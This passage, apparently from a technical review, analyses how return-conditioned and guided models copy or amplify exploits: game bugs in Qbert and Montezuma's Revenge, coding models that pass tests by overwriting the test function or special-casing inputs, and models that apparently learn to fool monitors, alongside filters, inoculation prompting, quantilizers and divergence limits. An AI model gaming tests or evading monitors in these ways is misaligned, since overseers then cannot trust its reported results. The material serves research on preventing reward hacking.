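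Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, found a less orderly relationship between requested and achieved reward, using a simpler network that chooses an action from the current state and the average reward requested per remaining step. They trained it on a simulated walking robot, with data from a mediocre policy and an expert. On a scale where the expert scores 100, requesting 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The trained policy could imitate either source but nothing in between. They chose a separate target for each task, ranging from 40 to 110, and say that choosing a target without trying the policy out is an open problem.

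The choice of target return greatly affects the score. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of network as Emmons and colleagues but always requested an expert's return. On one set of mostly poor attempts by a simulated running robot, Emmons and colleagues scored 38.0 with a target of 40, but with the expert's return as the target, the score was −0.4, slightly worse than random actions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the target. Across the tasks they examined, the achieved return typically tracked the requested return up to about the highest return in the data, and beyond that it fell sharply where most of the data were poor.

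The decision transformer didn't collapse, and it scored 34.5 on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the requested return. A transformer receives the requested return and the state as separate entries, so it can give the first very little weight. To test this, they joined the two into a single entry. The modified model followed the request more closely, but its performance fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. The original model's stability therefore seems to come from ignoring targets that high. When a very high target produces reasonable behaviour, that behaviour may be roughly what a lower target would have produced.

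Never requesting more than the highest recorded return is a simple precaution, but the best target for the simpler network was 80 percent of that maximum on one dataset and the full maximum on two others. Nguyen and colleagues instead changed the training by showing the policy high-return attempts more often. They also raised the labels of the top 5 percent of attempts to the recorded maximum or beyond and trained the policy to predict the same actions, so that an excessive request produces behaviour like that of the best attempts. The simpler network's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5 over nine datasets, and from −0.4 to 40.4 on the running-robot data.

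This works on simulated robots because chance plays little part in their returns, so the attempts with the highest returns are good ones. But in the opening gamble, the top 5 percent of attempts are the 50 lucky wins, so the same training would teach the policy to take the risky action whenever it receives an excessive request.

### Strengthening a request with guidance

The β setting in the robot policies is an example of guidance, which lets a user go beyond the top label without inventing a new one. A guided model samples in proportion to

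p(x) · p(label | x)^w

where w, the guidance weight, is another name for β. A weight of 1 is ordinary conditioning, and a weight of 0 ignores the label, as *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) explains.

The most common version, classifier-free guidance, doesn't need a separate classifier. Developers train one model to generate outputs both with and without a label. By Bayes' rule, p(label | x) is proportional to p(x | label)/p(x), so the formula becomes

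p(x | label)^w · p(x)^(1 − w)

When w is above 1, the second exponent is negative, so the model moves towards the labelled output and away from its ordinary output.

If a finished output either certainly earns the label or certainly doesn't, the exponent should make no difference, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. But image generators refine noise in stages, and *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the formula to the unfinished images. These images may or may not end up earning the label, so guidance can change the result even when the labeler is completely consistent.

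Guidance can correct the excessive caution that Russo describes. For the actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, a guidance weight of 100 raises the better action's share of choices from 50.5 to 88 percent. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* proves that, under certain conditions, any such strengthening improves on the original policy if the label reflects an action's true advantage. Guidance can also amplify estimation errors. If the model estimated the worse action's success rate at 51 percent instead of 49.5, the same weight would give that action 73 percent of the choices.

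A high weight also favours outputs that are certain to get the label over outputs that deserve it but sometimes miss it. Suppose that 1 output in 10 is good and gets the label 80 percent of the time, 1 in 1,000 is an exploit that always gets it, and the rest never get it. With the same label and data, exploits make up 1.2 percent of the output at w = 1, 8.5 percent at w = 10 and 89 percent at w = 30.

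*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that in image generation, guidance weights above 1 make images match the request better but often reduce their variety and oversaturate their colours. In robotics, guidance can produce movements that no one recorded. *Meituan-Robotics-0* generates one series of actions without a label and one with the positive label, starting from the same random noise, and combines them. Suppose the unlabelled action moves an arm at 10 centimetres per second and the positive one at 12. Under the usual formula, a weight of 2 gives 2 × 12 − 10, or 14 centimetres per second, even if the arm never moved that fast in any recorded episode.

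## High returns earned through bugs and loopholes

A recorded attempt can also score high because the scoring has a flaw. An earlier agent, a person or a script pressing buttons at random comes across the flaw, and the record then shows a high return but not how it was earned.

### The Qbert bug

In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play it. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play one game, selected the top 50 by score alone, and combined their changes.

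One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms started blinking and the score rose to nearly 1 million before time ran out.

The trick was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, each of which began with a random delay of up to 30 steps. It still averaged 263,242, almost entirely because of the eight successful games. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A professional gamer's score is 13,455.

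Labels based on expected return, which correct for luck, would not help much here. If a method like ESPER grouped all 30 games as the same behaviour, it would label each about 263,000, which is 16 times the next-best network's average. The exploit would therefore keep the top label.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a Qbert strategy that doesn't rely on a bug. The agent waits until an enemy is beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeats this instead of finishing the level. The rules allow this, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the people using the score wanted.

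### How exploits get into the record

Finding a bug doesn't take much skill. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search method that saves promising situations in a game, returns to them, and takes random actions from there, keeping whichever route scores higher. It tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a game about collecting keys and treasure in an underground maze. The search got through the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring attempt used a little-known bug called the treasure room curse, which lets the player stay in a room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. If the best attempt from each successful run had been saved as a dataset, 89 percent of the attempts in it would have used the bug.

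Agents that start from expert play can still learn exploits if later training rewards score. The agents in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) learned from both reward and 14 expert demonstrations. In some games, they exploited an unreported bug and scored up to 804,900 points. The researchers excluded these games from their averages, but anyone reusing the raw recordings would also need to remove them.

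Some bugs stay hidden for years. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in the same game, in a room with a rolling skull. If the player touches the skull's platform from a certain side while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player collects a reward. Older recordings of the game may contain this bug without anyone having noticed.

Some exploits earn only modest scores. In Atari's Tennis, random play loses many more points than it wins. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that agents therefore learn not to serve. Not serving earns a return of zero, which is better than most early attempts.

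### What a return-conditioned model would copy

Suppose a decision transformer's training data includes the eight successful Qbert games, and someone requests a return of 1 million. The only recorded games with that return from the opening position are the ones that used the bug, so the model predicts the actions in those games, which are to complete the first level and then hop about. Nothing in the data distinguishes points the designers intended from points they didn't, so the model can do this without any concept of cheating.

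The requested return falls as the model scores points. Once the model has scored 990,000 points, the remaining request is only 10,000, which is an ordinary return. But the blinking platforms appear only in games that used the bug, so the model keeps copying those games.

The original network triggered the bug in 8 of 30 games, so a model that imitates it closely would probably trigger it about as often.

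Long exploits also take up a large share of the data. Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed up to 25,000 steps per game, and the Atari datasets that Chen and colleagues used for the decision transformer had 500,000 steps each. Two full-length exploit games would fill a tenth of such a dataset. Chen and colleagues also trained imitators on the top 10 percent of the data by return, counting steps rather than games, so those two games would have been the entire training set.

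Whether a request for a particular return produces exploits depends on which returns the recorded exploits earned. Suppose a record of about 10,000 games includes 1,000 honest games with returns near 10,000 and 100 honest games with returns near 16,000, the highest return from honest play. The table compares three versions of this record. The first has no exploits, the second adds ten games that used a bug to reach 1 million, and the third adds those ten plus 250 exploits with returns near 10,000 and 100 with returns near 16,000.

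| Requested return | No exploits in the data | Exploits only at the top | Exploits at ordinary returns too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | No examples to copy | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of exploits among the games a perfectly trained model would copy. If the data contains no exploits, a model asked for 1 million has to extrapolate and could find the bug only by accident. If exploits appear only among the top games, only extreme requests are dangerous, but a request can be extreme without including a huge number. A request for the top 0.1 percent of games would return only exploits, and a request for the top 1 percent would return exploits 10 percent of the time.

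Exploits can earn ordinary returns, as when an agent finds a bug just before time runs out. The same exploit can also rank high in one dataset and average in another. When *Go-Explore* searched with information about rooms and levels, its highest scores came from attempts that solved many levels, and the top scores averaged 148,220. Without that information, when the treasure room curse dominated, they averaged 57,439. In a dataset that combined the two, many of the exploits would have middling scores.

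### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have trained a return-conditioned model on data with known exploits and counted how often it reproduced them. The table is therefore an inference from Bayes' rule, and real models may follow their requests less closely. Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on Qbert, using recordings from a different agent. They requested a return of 2,500 and got 2,216 on average, which gives no sign of the bug. But they warned that someone could produce unintended behaviour by tampering with the rewards in the training data.

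Marks proposed related experiments in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). One would check whether an agent that starts from recorded play and then learns from its own attempts discovers the Qbert bug, and whether the behaviour appears suddenly or gradually. Another would use a small simulated garden where an agent can put a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Because Marks wanted to begin with demonstrations of the task done properly, these experiments would test whether an agent finds an exploit. To test whether an agent copies exploits, researchers would need to start with a known number of them in the data and then vary the requested return.

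Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues made the nearest existing measurement in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), where they trained small models to complete Sudoku grids. Their data included 500,000 grids labelled valid, but 500 of these were invalid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in the digit 7.

A model trained to imitate the grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7 percent of the time. A perfect imitator would have produced the mislabelled kind of grid only 0.1 percent of the time, so most of this model's failures were presumably ordinary mistakes. The researchers also trained a classifier on the labels and used reinforcement learning to raise the score it gave a model's grids. About 85 percent of that model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15 percent were valid.

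Pang and colleagues provide some support for the view that imitation amplifies a flaw less than searching for reward does. But their mislabelled grids had the same label as 499,500 good ones. If the mislabelled grids had been given a higher score than the good ones, a model asked for that score would have produced only mislabelled grids.

### Passing the tests as a quality label

Developers of language models that write code often have a model attempt each problem several times, run tests on the results, and train the model to imitate the attempts that pass. A pass is the highest quality label in this setup, so attempts that pass by exploiting a loophole get the same label as honest solutions.

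A model can pass a coding problem's tests without solving the problem in several ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a program that exits with a success code before the tests can check anything, and another that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the model can replace the test function with its own. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a similar environment, where a program earns 3 points if it passes the real tests or if the model's own version of the test function runs without an error, and another 0.5 if it compiles. Sorting such attempts by reward would not separate the exploits from the solutions.

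If a fraction e of attempts pass through an exploit and a fraction s pass honestly, then

share of exploits among passing attempts = e/(e + s)

The share of passing attempts that are exploits therefore depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts use a working exploit. On a problem the model solves 90 percent of the time, exploits make up 1.1 percent of the passing attempts. On a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, they make up half. If a test contradicts the problem's description, programs that follow the description can't pass, and every passing attempt is an exploit. Developers who concentrate on hard problems, where the model has most to learn, will collect more exploits unless their tests are sound.

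*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures hacking partly with benchmarks that contain contradictory tests. The model is instructed to stop if it finds such a test and not to force the code to pass. On a separate set of 100 coding tasks, another language model judges the answers, and any way of passing without solving the task counts as a hack.

### How common test exploits are

Measured rates of exploitation vary widely with a model's training and instructions. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent such exploits, used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. The model was told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that it could overwrite this function. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. It began exploiting the loophole regularly after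 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

By the end of training, 79 percent of the model's answers passed only its own version of the tests. In another 14 percent, the model wrote a correct solution but replaced the tests anyway. At least 79 percent of the answers that the flawed check accepted were therefore wrong.

Some of the replacement functions returned without checking anything. Others checked only the easy examples in the problem statement, or printed the results instead of comparing them with the right answers. In a single run whose prompt explained how the tests worked, the rate was about 21 percent.

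These figures show that a behaviour can be nearly absent from a model's early attempts and dominate its later ones. A dataset that combines attempts from different stages of training could therefore contain attempts with the behaviour and attempts without it. The figures don't measure how often commercial models exploit tests in ordinary use, because the environment contains a deliberate loophole.

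Selecting outputs by test results also keeps the most effective exploits. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the model's first attempts to rewrite the tests usually failed because its own solutions could not pass the new checks. It went back to trying to solve the problems, had little success, and then began rewriting tests again in a different way. Training on passing attempts would discard most of the early failures and keep the later versions that worked.

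Models can also exploit tests during use, without further training. *COBALT* (2026), which trains coding models on recorded attempts, gave language models feedback from faulty tests and let them revise their programs. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy these tests. Adding examples with faulty tests to the training data reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Removing or marking exploits

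Known exploits can be removed before training. Go-Explore excluded every attempt that triggered the treasure room curse, then trained policies using the best remaining attempts as demonstrations. Enough good attempts remained for these policies to average 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert.

Their filter worked because they knew what to look for. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* uses an equally specific rule for the skull-room bug, which could only have been written after the bug was discovered. The program ends an attempt if a reward arrives while a small patch of the screen matches stored pictures of the room and a second visual condition holds.

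Developers can also repair the environment. *First return, then explore* (2020) fixed an error in how Montezuma's Revenge handled scores above 1 million. One version of its agent had also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, which led it into a separate bug that blocked progress on the last life. For that version, each game ended at the first death. Such repairs affect only future recordings, so older ones keep their misleading returns.

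A filter that misses some exploits works better for some requests than for others. If exploits make up half of all passing programs, removing 90 percent of the exploits lowers their share to 9 percent. But if the only ten Qbert games to reach 1 million points used the bug, removing nine would still leave an exploit as the only example of that return. A perfectly trained model asked for 1 million points would copy it every time. In practice, a single example may be too little for a model to learn from.

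Filters can also discard good work while letting exploits through. Suppose someone collected 79 exploits and 14 correct programs, the proportions in *Steering RL Training*, and used a filter that classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. About 8 exploits and 13 correct programs would remain, so exploits would make up 39 percent of the filtered data. If the filter were 70 percent accurate, they would make up 71 percent.

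Giving exploits their own label, instead of deleting them, would let a model learn from the useful parts of those attempts. The user would then request a high return without the exploit label. Like deletion, this depends on detecting the exploits, because an unlabeled exploit looks like a legitimate success.

### When the filtered answers are all honest

Removing every exploit from the final answers may still not be enough. Researchers tested this in 2025 by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems. Each prompt included several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and the model wrote one in 28 percent of its answers.

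The researchers then built a training set with no special-casing. They generated ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to help remove remaining exploits. They inspected the data by hand and caught two or three that the model had missed. This left 146 examples, each with some reasoning followed by a program.

Before training on these examples, the researchers deleted the instruction that had encouraged special-casing. The trained model then special-cased more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction, the rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

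A model that had learned the filtered data perfectly would never special-case on problems like these. The increase must therefore come from how the model generalised from its examples. The reasoning is a likely cause, because the filter judged only the programs, while the new model learned from the reasoning too. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In one passage, about finding the smallest of three numbers, the model noted that a test expected the wrong answer and considered adding a condition to satisfy it, but then wrote a correct program.

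The effect depended on how often the model already special-cased. The same examples made GPT-4o special-case more often, but they lowered the rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. For every model, deleting the instruction led to more special-casing than leaving it in. The effect therefore can't come only from hidden patterns that GPT-4o-mini recognises in its own writing.

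The researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest test of the explanation. They also compared the result with training on only exploits and found nearly as much special-casing. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the exploit-trained model had the encouraging instruction in its training prompts and could have learned to special-case mainly when the instruction was present. The researchers think it very unlikely that the effect explains exploits by today's leading models. The result still shows that training data can contain unwanted behaviour even when every answer is labelled correctly.

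### Naming the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting reverses this arrangement. Developers leave the exploits in training but add an instruction that asks for them, then remove it when people use the model. The instruction works like the "bad" token in conditional training. If the model learns to associate exploits with the instruction, it should produce fewer exploits without it.

*Steering RL Training* tried several such instructions. One said the model's only goal was to pass the tests. Another said the developers were looking for weaknesses in the environment and wanted the model to exploit any it found. Some versions also explained exactly how to overwrite the test function.

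Once the instruction was gone, some models rarely used the exploit, while others used it almost always. The most protective instruction combined the goal of passing the tests with the explanation of the loophole, but it also reduced coding ability the most. Writing that explanation, like building a filter, requires knowing the exploit in advance.

The inconsistency may have arisen because every training prompt contained the instruction. Conditional training uses both "good" and "bad" tokens, but a model trained only on requests for exploits has no examples of how to respond without such a request, so its behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises.

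Other tests have been more favourable. According to *Steering RL Training*, earlier work reduced exploits this way in a 7-billion-parameter model that learned by imitation. Anthropic also found that the method kept a larger model from developing wider misbehaviour after it learned exploits through reinforcement learning. This is a different benefit, since a model could keep exploiting tests without becoming harmful in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that trying to change how a model interprets its exploits by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents did not protect against such wider misbehaviour.

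### How accurate a monitor needs to be

*Steering RL Training* also tested monitors, programs that flag suspected exploits during training. Screening leaves the flagged answers out of training, much like filtering a dataset. A penalty instead lowers each flagged answer's reward by the amount a correct solution receives, so the model learns to avoid similar answers. The closest equivalent to the penalty in imitation learning is unlikelihood training.

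With a perfect monitor, the final exploit rate was about zero under the penalty and 0.9 percent under screening. Both models solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. The small increase under screening resembles the GPT-4o-mini result. Answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests did not count as exploits, so they stayed in the training data, and this behaviour became more common.

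Accuracy alone did not predict which imperfect monitors would work. When the researchers reversed 10 percent of a perfect monitor's verdicts and used it with a penalty, one of three models learned the exploit, and the average exploit rate was 15 percent. A probe that checks the network's internal activity for signs of exploits was right only 80 percent of the time, but with a penalty it kept the rate at zero. The researchers suggest it may have detected early signs of the behaviour as well as completed exploits.

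The weakest monitor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right about half the time. It caught around 85 to 95 percent of exploits but also flagged many honest answers. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but two of the three models trained with screening learned the exploit. Coding ability suffered in both cases. Across all the monitors, lower accuracy went with worse coding, but accuracy had no clear relationship with the rate of exploits. With only three runs per setting, a single failure changes the averages considerably.

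One cause of these failures was a monitor that screened out too many answers, so the few exploits it missed made up a large part of what remained. Another was a penalty that was too small. Under the reward scheme in *From Rebound to Remedy*, a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. If a monitor catches 90 percent of exploits and the penalty is 3 points, an exploit earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. The exploit remains the better choice unless the penalty exceeds 3.33 points.

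Some models also seem to have learned to fool the monitor. In the runs where a model learned the exploit despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the answers became unusually long, and the language-model monitor was worse at judging long answers. There were too few runs to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a monitor is also a labeler, and the exploits left in a filtered dataset are the ones that both the tests and the monitor missed.

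## Whether a moderate target avoids the problem

Filters and monitors miss some exploits, so a developer has to assume a few remain in the data. A user can still make a less extreme request, such as a score in the top tenth instead of the highest on record. This limits how common any exploit can become, but it only helps if exploits were rare to begin with.

### The 1/q bound

By Bayes' rule, a request for a label returns an output x with frequency p(label | x) · p(x)/q, where q is the selection fraction. A probability can't exceed 1, so

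p(x | label) ≤ p(x)/q

The same holds for any group of outputs. If exploits make up a fraction δ of the base distribution, they make up at most δ/q of what a perfectly trained model produces on request.

Suppose δ is 0.001. A request for the top tenth (q = 0.1) can raise the share of exploits to at most 1 percent, but a request for the top thousandth (q = 0.001) can raise it to 100 percent, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The share reaches these limits if every exploit earns the label.

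The bound holds whatever the exploits are and however far above the cut-off they score. It also applies to harm, so if each output's harm is measured as zero or more, the average harm after the request is at most 1/q times the average before it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor studied this kind of selection in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by their likelihood. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that a quantilizer using the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution, and one using the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. Among strategies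 that keep harm within these limits, quantilizing is optimal. A perfectly trained model asked for a score in the top tenth is a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

Taylor's bound is relative, so it is only as good as the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the assumption precisely. Suppose that the score overstates quality by at most k on average over the base distribution, and never understates it. Then

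average true quality ≥ average score − k/q

If k is 0.05, error accounts for at most 0.5 points of the average score in the top tenth and at most 5 points in the top hundredth.

The guarantee weakens if the score sometimes understates quality. Suppose that nine tenths of actions are 1 point better than their scores and the other tenth are 9 points worse. The average error over the base distribution is zero, but the overrated tenth could be the tenth with the highest scores, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then choose only from that tenth. Carey proves that if there is no limit to how far the score can understate quality, only plain imitation has a guarantee. A strategy that sometimes takes actions the base distribution never contains also has no guarantee, which is a problem for real models because their errors can produce such actions.

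Carey tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated tasks. Each task had a flawed score and a separate measure of true performance.

- In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- In Hopper, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel forward without falling.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but true performance included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

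In all three tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning to raise the flawed score got high scores but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than a model that imitated all the recordings in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer that used the top 1 percent did much better than imitation, while milder ones barely improved on it. Moderation was a disadvantage there, presumably because the people who leaned furthest forward also tended to hop furthest.

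Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because its hidden penalty could only lower performance. But there were only 380 recorded games, so the top tenth was 38, which may be too few to learn from.

### Three ways to set a target

Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, lists three ways to tell a model how high to aim:

- **A fixed score** that the user would be happy with, such as 100.
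- **A percentile of past scores**, such as the 95th, which the developer updates as new attempts come in.
- **Weighting by exp(reward)**, where the model favours every outcome in proportion to the exponential of its reward.

The fraction of outputs that a fixed target score selects, q, depends on the model. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, as in the earlier threshold table but without the exploits. Asking for a score of at least 4 then selects the top 0.23 percent of outputs. If training raises every score by 2 points, the same target selects the top 8 percent. A percentile target keeps q constant and lets the required score rise.

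MIRI raises another objection to fixed targets. An agent that accepts any plan that is good enough might build a second agent that maximises the score, since that would be an effective way to reach the target. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution.

Marks's example of an agent with 10,000 recorded attempts helps compare percentiles with exponential weighting. One attempt has just found an exploit with a far higher reward than the rest. The top 5 percent is 500 attempts, so a model asked for that range would copy the exploit about once in 500 tries. A commenter replied that a single reward of 10,000, among ordinary ones of around 100, would change what the agent counts as a top-5-percent reward. Marks answered that the program calculates the target from the stored record, where one outlier moves the cut-off by a single place. The commenter's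 concern would apply if the model had to estimate the percentile itself.

Under exponential weighting, that one exploit would take over almost completely, because exp(10,000) is so much larger than exp(100). This happens even though the method has a built-in preference for the base distribution. Let π₀(x) be how often the base distribution contains x, and R(x) the reward. The weighted policy is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R(x))/Z

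where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A standard measure of how far a new policy π has moved from π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs of π. Substituting the formula for π\* shows that for any policy π,

average reward of π − KL(π ‖ π₀) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when π equals π\*. So weighting by exp(reward) gives exactly the policy that maximises the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is reward minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution.

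The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare an output was, so a large enough reward overcomes it. Suppose one output in a million is an exploit and all the others have the same reward. If the exploit's reward is 10 points higher, exploits make up 2 percent of the outputs after exponential weighting. If it is 20 points higher, they make up 99.8 percent. With a request for the top tenth, they would make up at most 0.001 percent in either case. Exponential weighting also depends on the reward's units, since doubling every reward turns a 10-point advantage into a 20-point one, whereas percentiles depend only on rank. Capping the reward helps because if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the weighting can raise one output's frequency relative to another's by at most a factor of e, about 2.7.

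Marks prefers the percentile target, and is more nervous about exponential weighting because it resembles an optimiser.

### Asking for about a score instead of at least a score

A request for "at least 4" allows outputs that score 40, which a request for "about 4" would exclude. Korbak and colleagues' "good" token sets a minimum, while a decision transformer's target return is an exact score.

Asking for an exact score instead of using a threshold makes a large difference in the earlier example, where 1 item in 1,000 is an exploit that scores around 6. Exploits make up 29 percent of the items that score at least 4, but only 1 percent of those that score almost exactly 4. Average quality is 1.26 in the first group and 1.97 in the second. The best possible threshold gives an average quality of about 1.62, and the best exact score, near 4.4, gives about 2.05. Asking for an exact score doesn't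 help if exploits usually earn that score. At a score of 6, they make up 92 percent of the items.

The 1/q bound doesn't account for this advantage. Only about 1 item in 1,000 scores between 3.9 and 4.1, so the bound would allow exploits to make up to 96 percent of that band. Exploits could dominate when q is small, but whether they do depends on what scores they receive.

A narrow band can also be worse than a threshold. If the exploits in this example all scored between 2.9 and 3.1, they would make up 14 percent of the items in that band but only 5 percent of those scoring 2.9 or more. A user who doesn't know where exploits score can't tell which request is safer.

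The commenter who disagreed with Marks also pointed out that some exploits give an agent control over its own score, so it could collect exactly the requested amount and then stop. This would hit an exact target more reliably than honest play, which sometimes overshoots or falls short. Because a decision transformer copies past attempts, the danger arises only if its data already contains attempts like this.

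### Limits on how far a policy can move

Developers often control exploits by limiting how far training can move a policy from its starting point. The protection depends on how they measure the distance. Besides the KL divergence, they can use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which takes the ratio of new to old frequency, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the old policy:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(x) · (π(x)/π₀(x) − 1)²

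Russo compared how much room each limit leaves for a rare action. Suppose that the old policy takes an action with probability δ and the new one takes it with probability p. That action alone adds (p − δ)²/δ to the χ² divergence, so a limit of ε means that

p ≤ δ + √(εδ)

For small δ, a χ² limit allows the action a share of at most order √δ. The action adds about p · log(1/δ) to the KL divergence, so a KL limit allows a share of order 1/log(1/δ), which shrinks far more slowly as δ falls. With both limits set to 1, an action that the old policy took once in a million times can reach a share of 0.1 percent under χ² and 9.5 percent under KL.

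Conditioning can be included in this comparison because requesting the top fraction q moves the policy by a known amount. The χ² divergence is 1/q − 1 and the KL divergence is log(1/q), which are 9 and 2.3 for the top tenth. The table gives the largest share an exploit could have under a request for the top tenth, and under any other policy whose divergence is no larger.

| What limits the policy | Exploit that began at 1 in 1,000 | Exploit that began at 1 in 1,000,000 |
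|---|---|---|
| A request for the top tenth | 1% | 0.001% |
| A χ² divergence of at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| A KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 43% | 20% |

A request for the top tenth is the safest of the three because it limits how much the probability of each output can increase. The divergences are averages, so a policy can use all of the allowed divergence to make one exploit more likely.

Russo also proves that asking for success solves an optimisation problem with a χ² limit on how far the policy can move from the data. To a first approximation, it gives the largest improvement of any policy within that limit. The developer doesn't choose the limit, which depends on how much the recorded actions differ in their chance of success.

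A KL limit can fail completely if the score has heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, and a policy behaves normally except that one output in 100,000 scores a million. Its average score rises by about 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. If those extreme scores are all error, the developer sees a large improvement in score and almost no KL divergence, but true quality has not changed. Capping the score prevents this failure.

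### Measured curves of true quality

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected outputs by the imitations' scores. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the finding as a curve that rises and then falls, less steeply when the imitating model is larger or was trained on more data.

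Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same curve in small artificial environments, such as grids an agent has to cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and trained on each proxy with increasing strength. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They explain the fall geometrically. A policy can keep improving in one direction only until it meets a limit, such as an action it already takes every time. It must then change direction, and the new direction can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

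Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers per question, used a reward model to choose one, and counted how often the chosen answer was correct. As before, taking the best of N answers is similar to asking for the top 1/N. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

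They then added a penalty for unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the language model. It predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unusual the answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the answer's score. Training the network requires example questions but no information about which answers are right.

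The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

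The penalty reduced the decline on every test set, although the network was trained only on GSM8K questions. On the two harder sets, the best method used the penalty alone, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model. The reward model's scores made selection worse there, and no choice of N would have made them as useful as the penalty.

Part of the effect may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues show an answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved to 996th. The answer was long, detailed and wrong, and it left out the final line required by the instructions. If the reward model tends to favour answers without that line, some of the measured decline reflects wrong formatting rather than worse reasoning.

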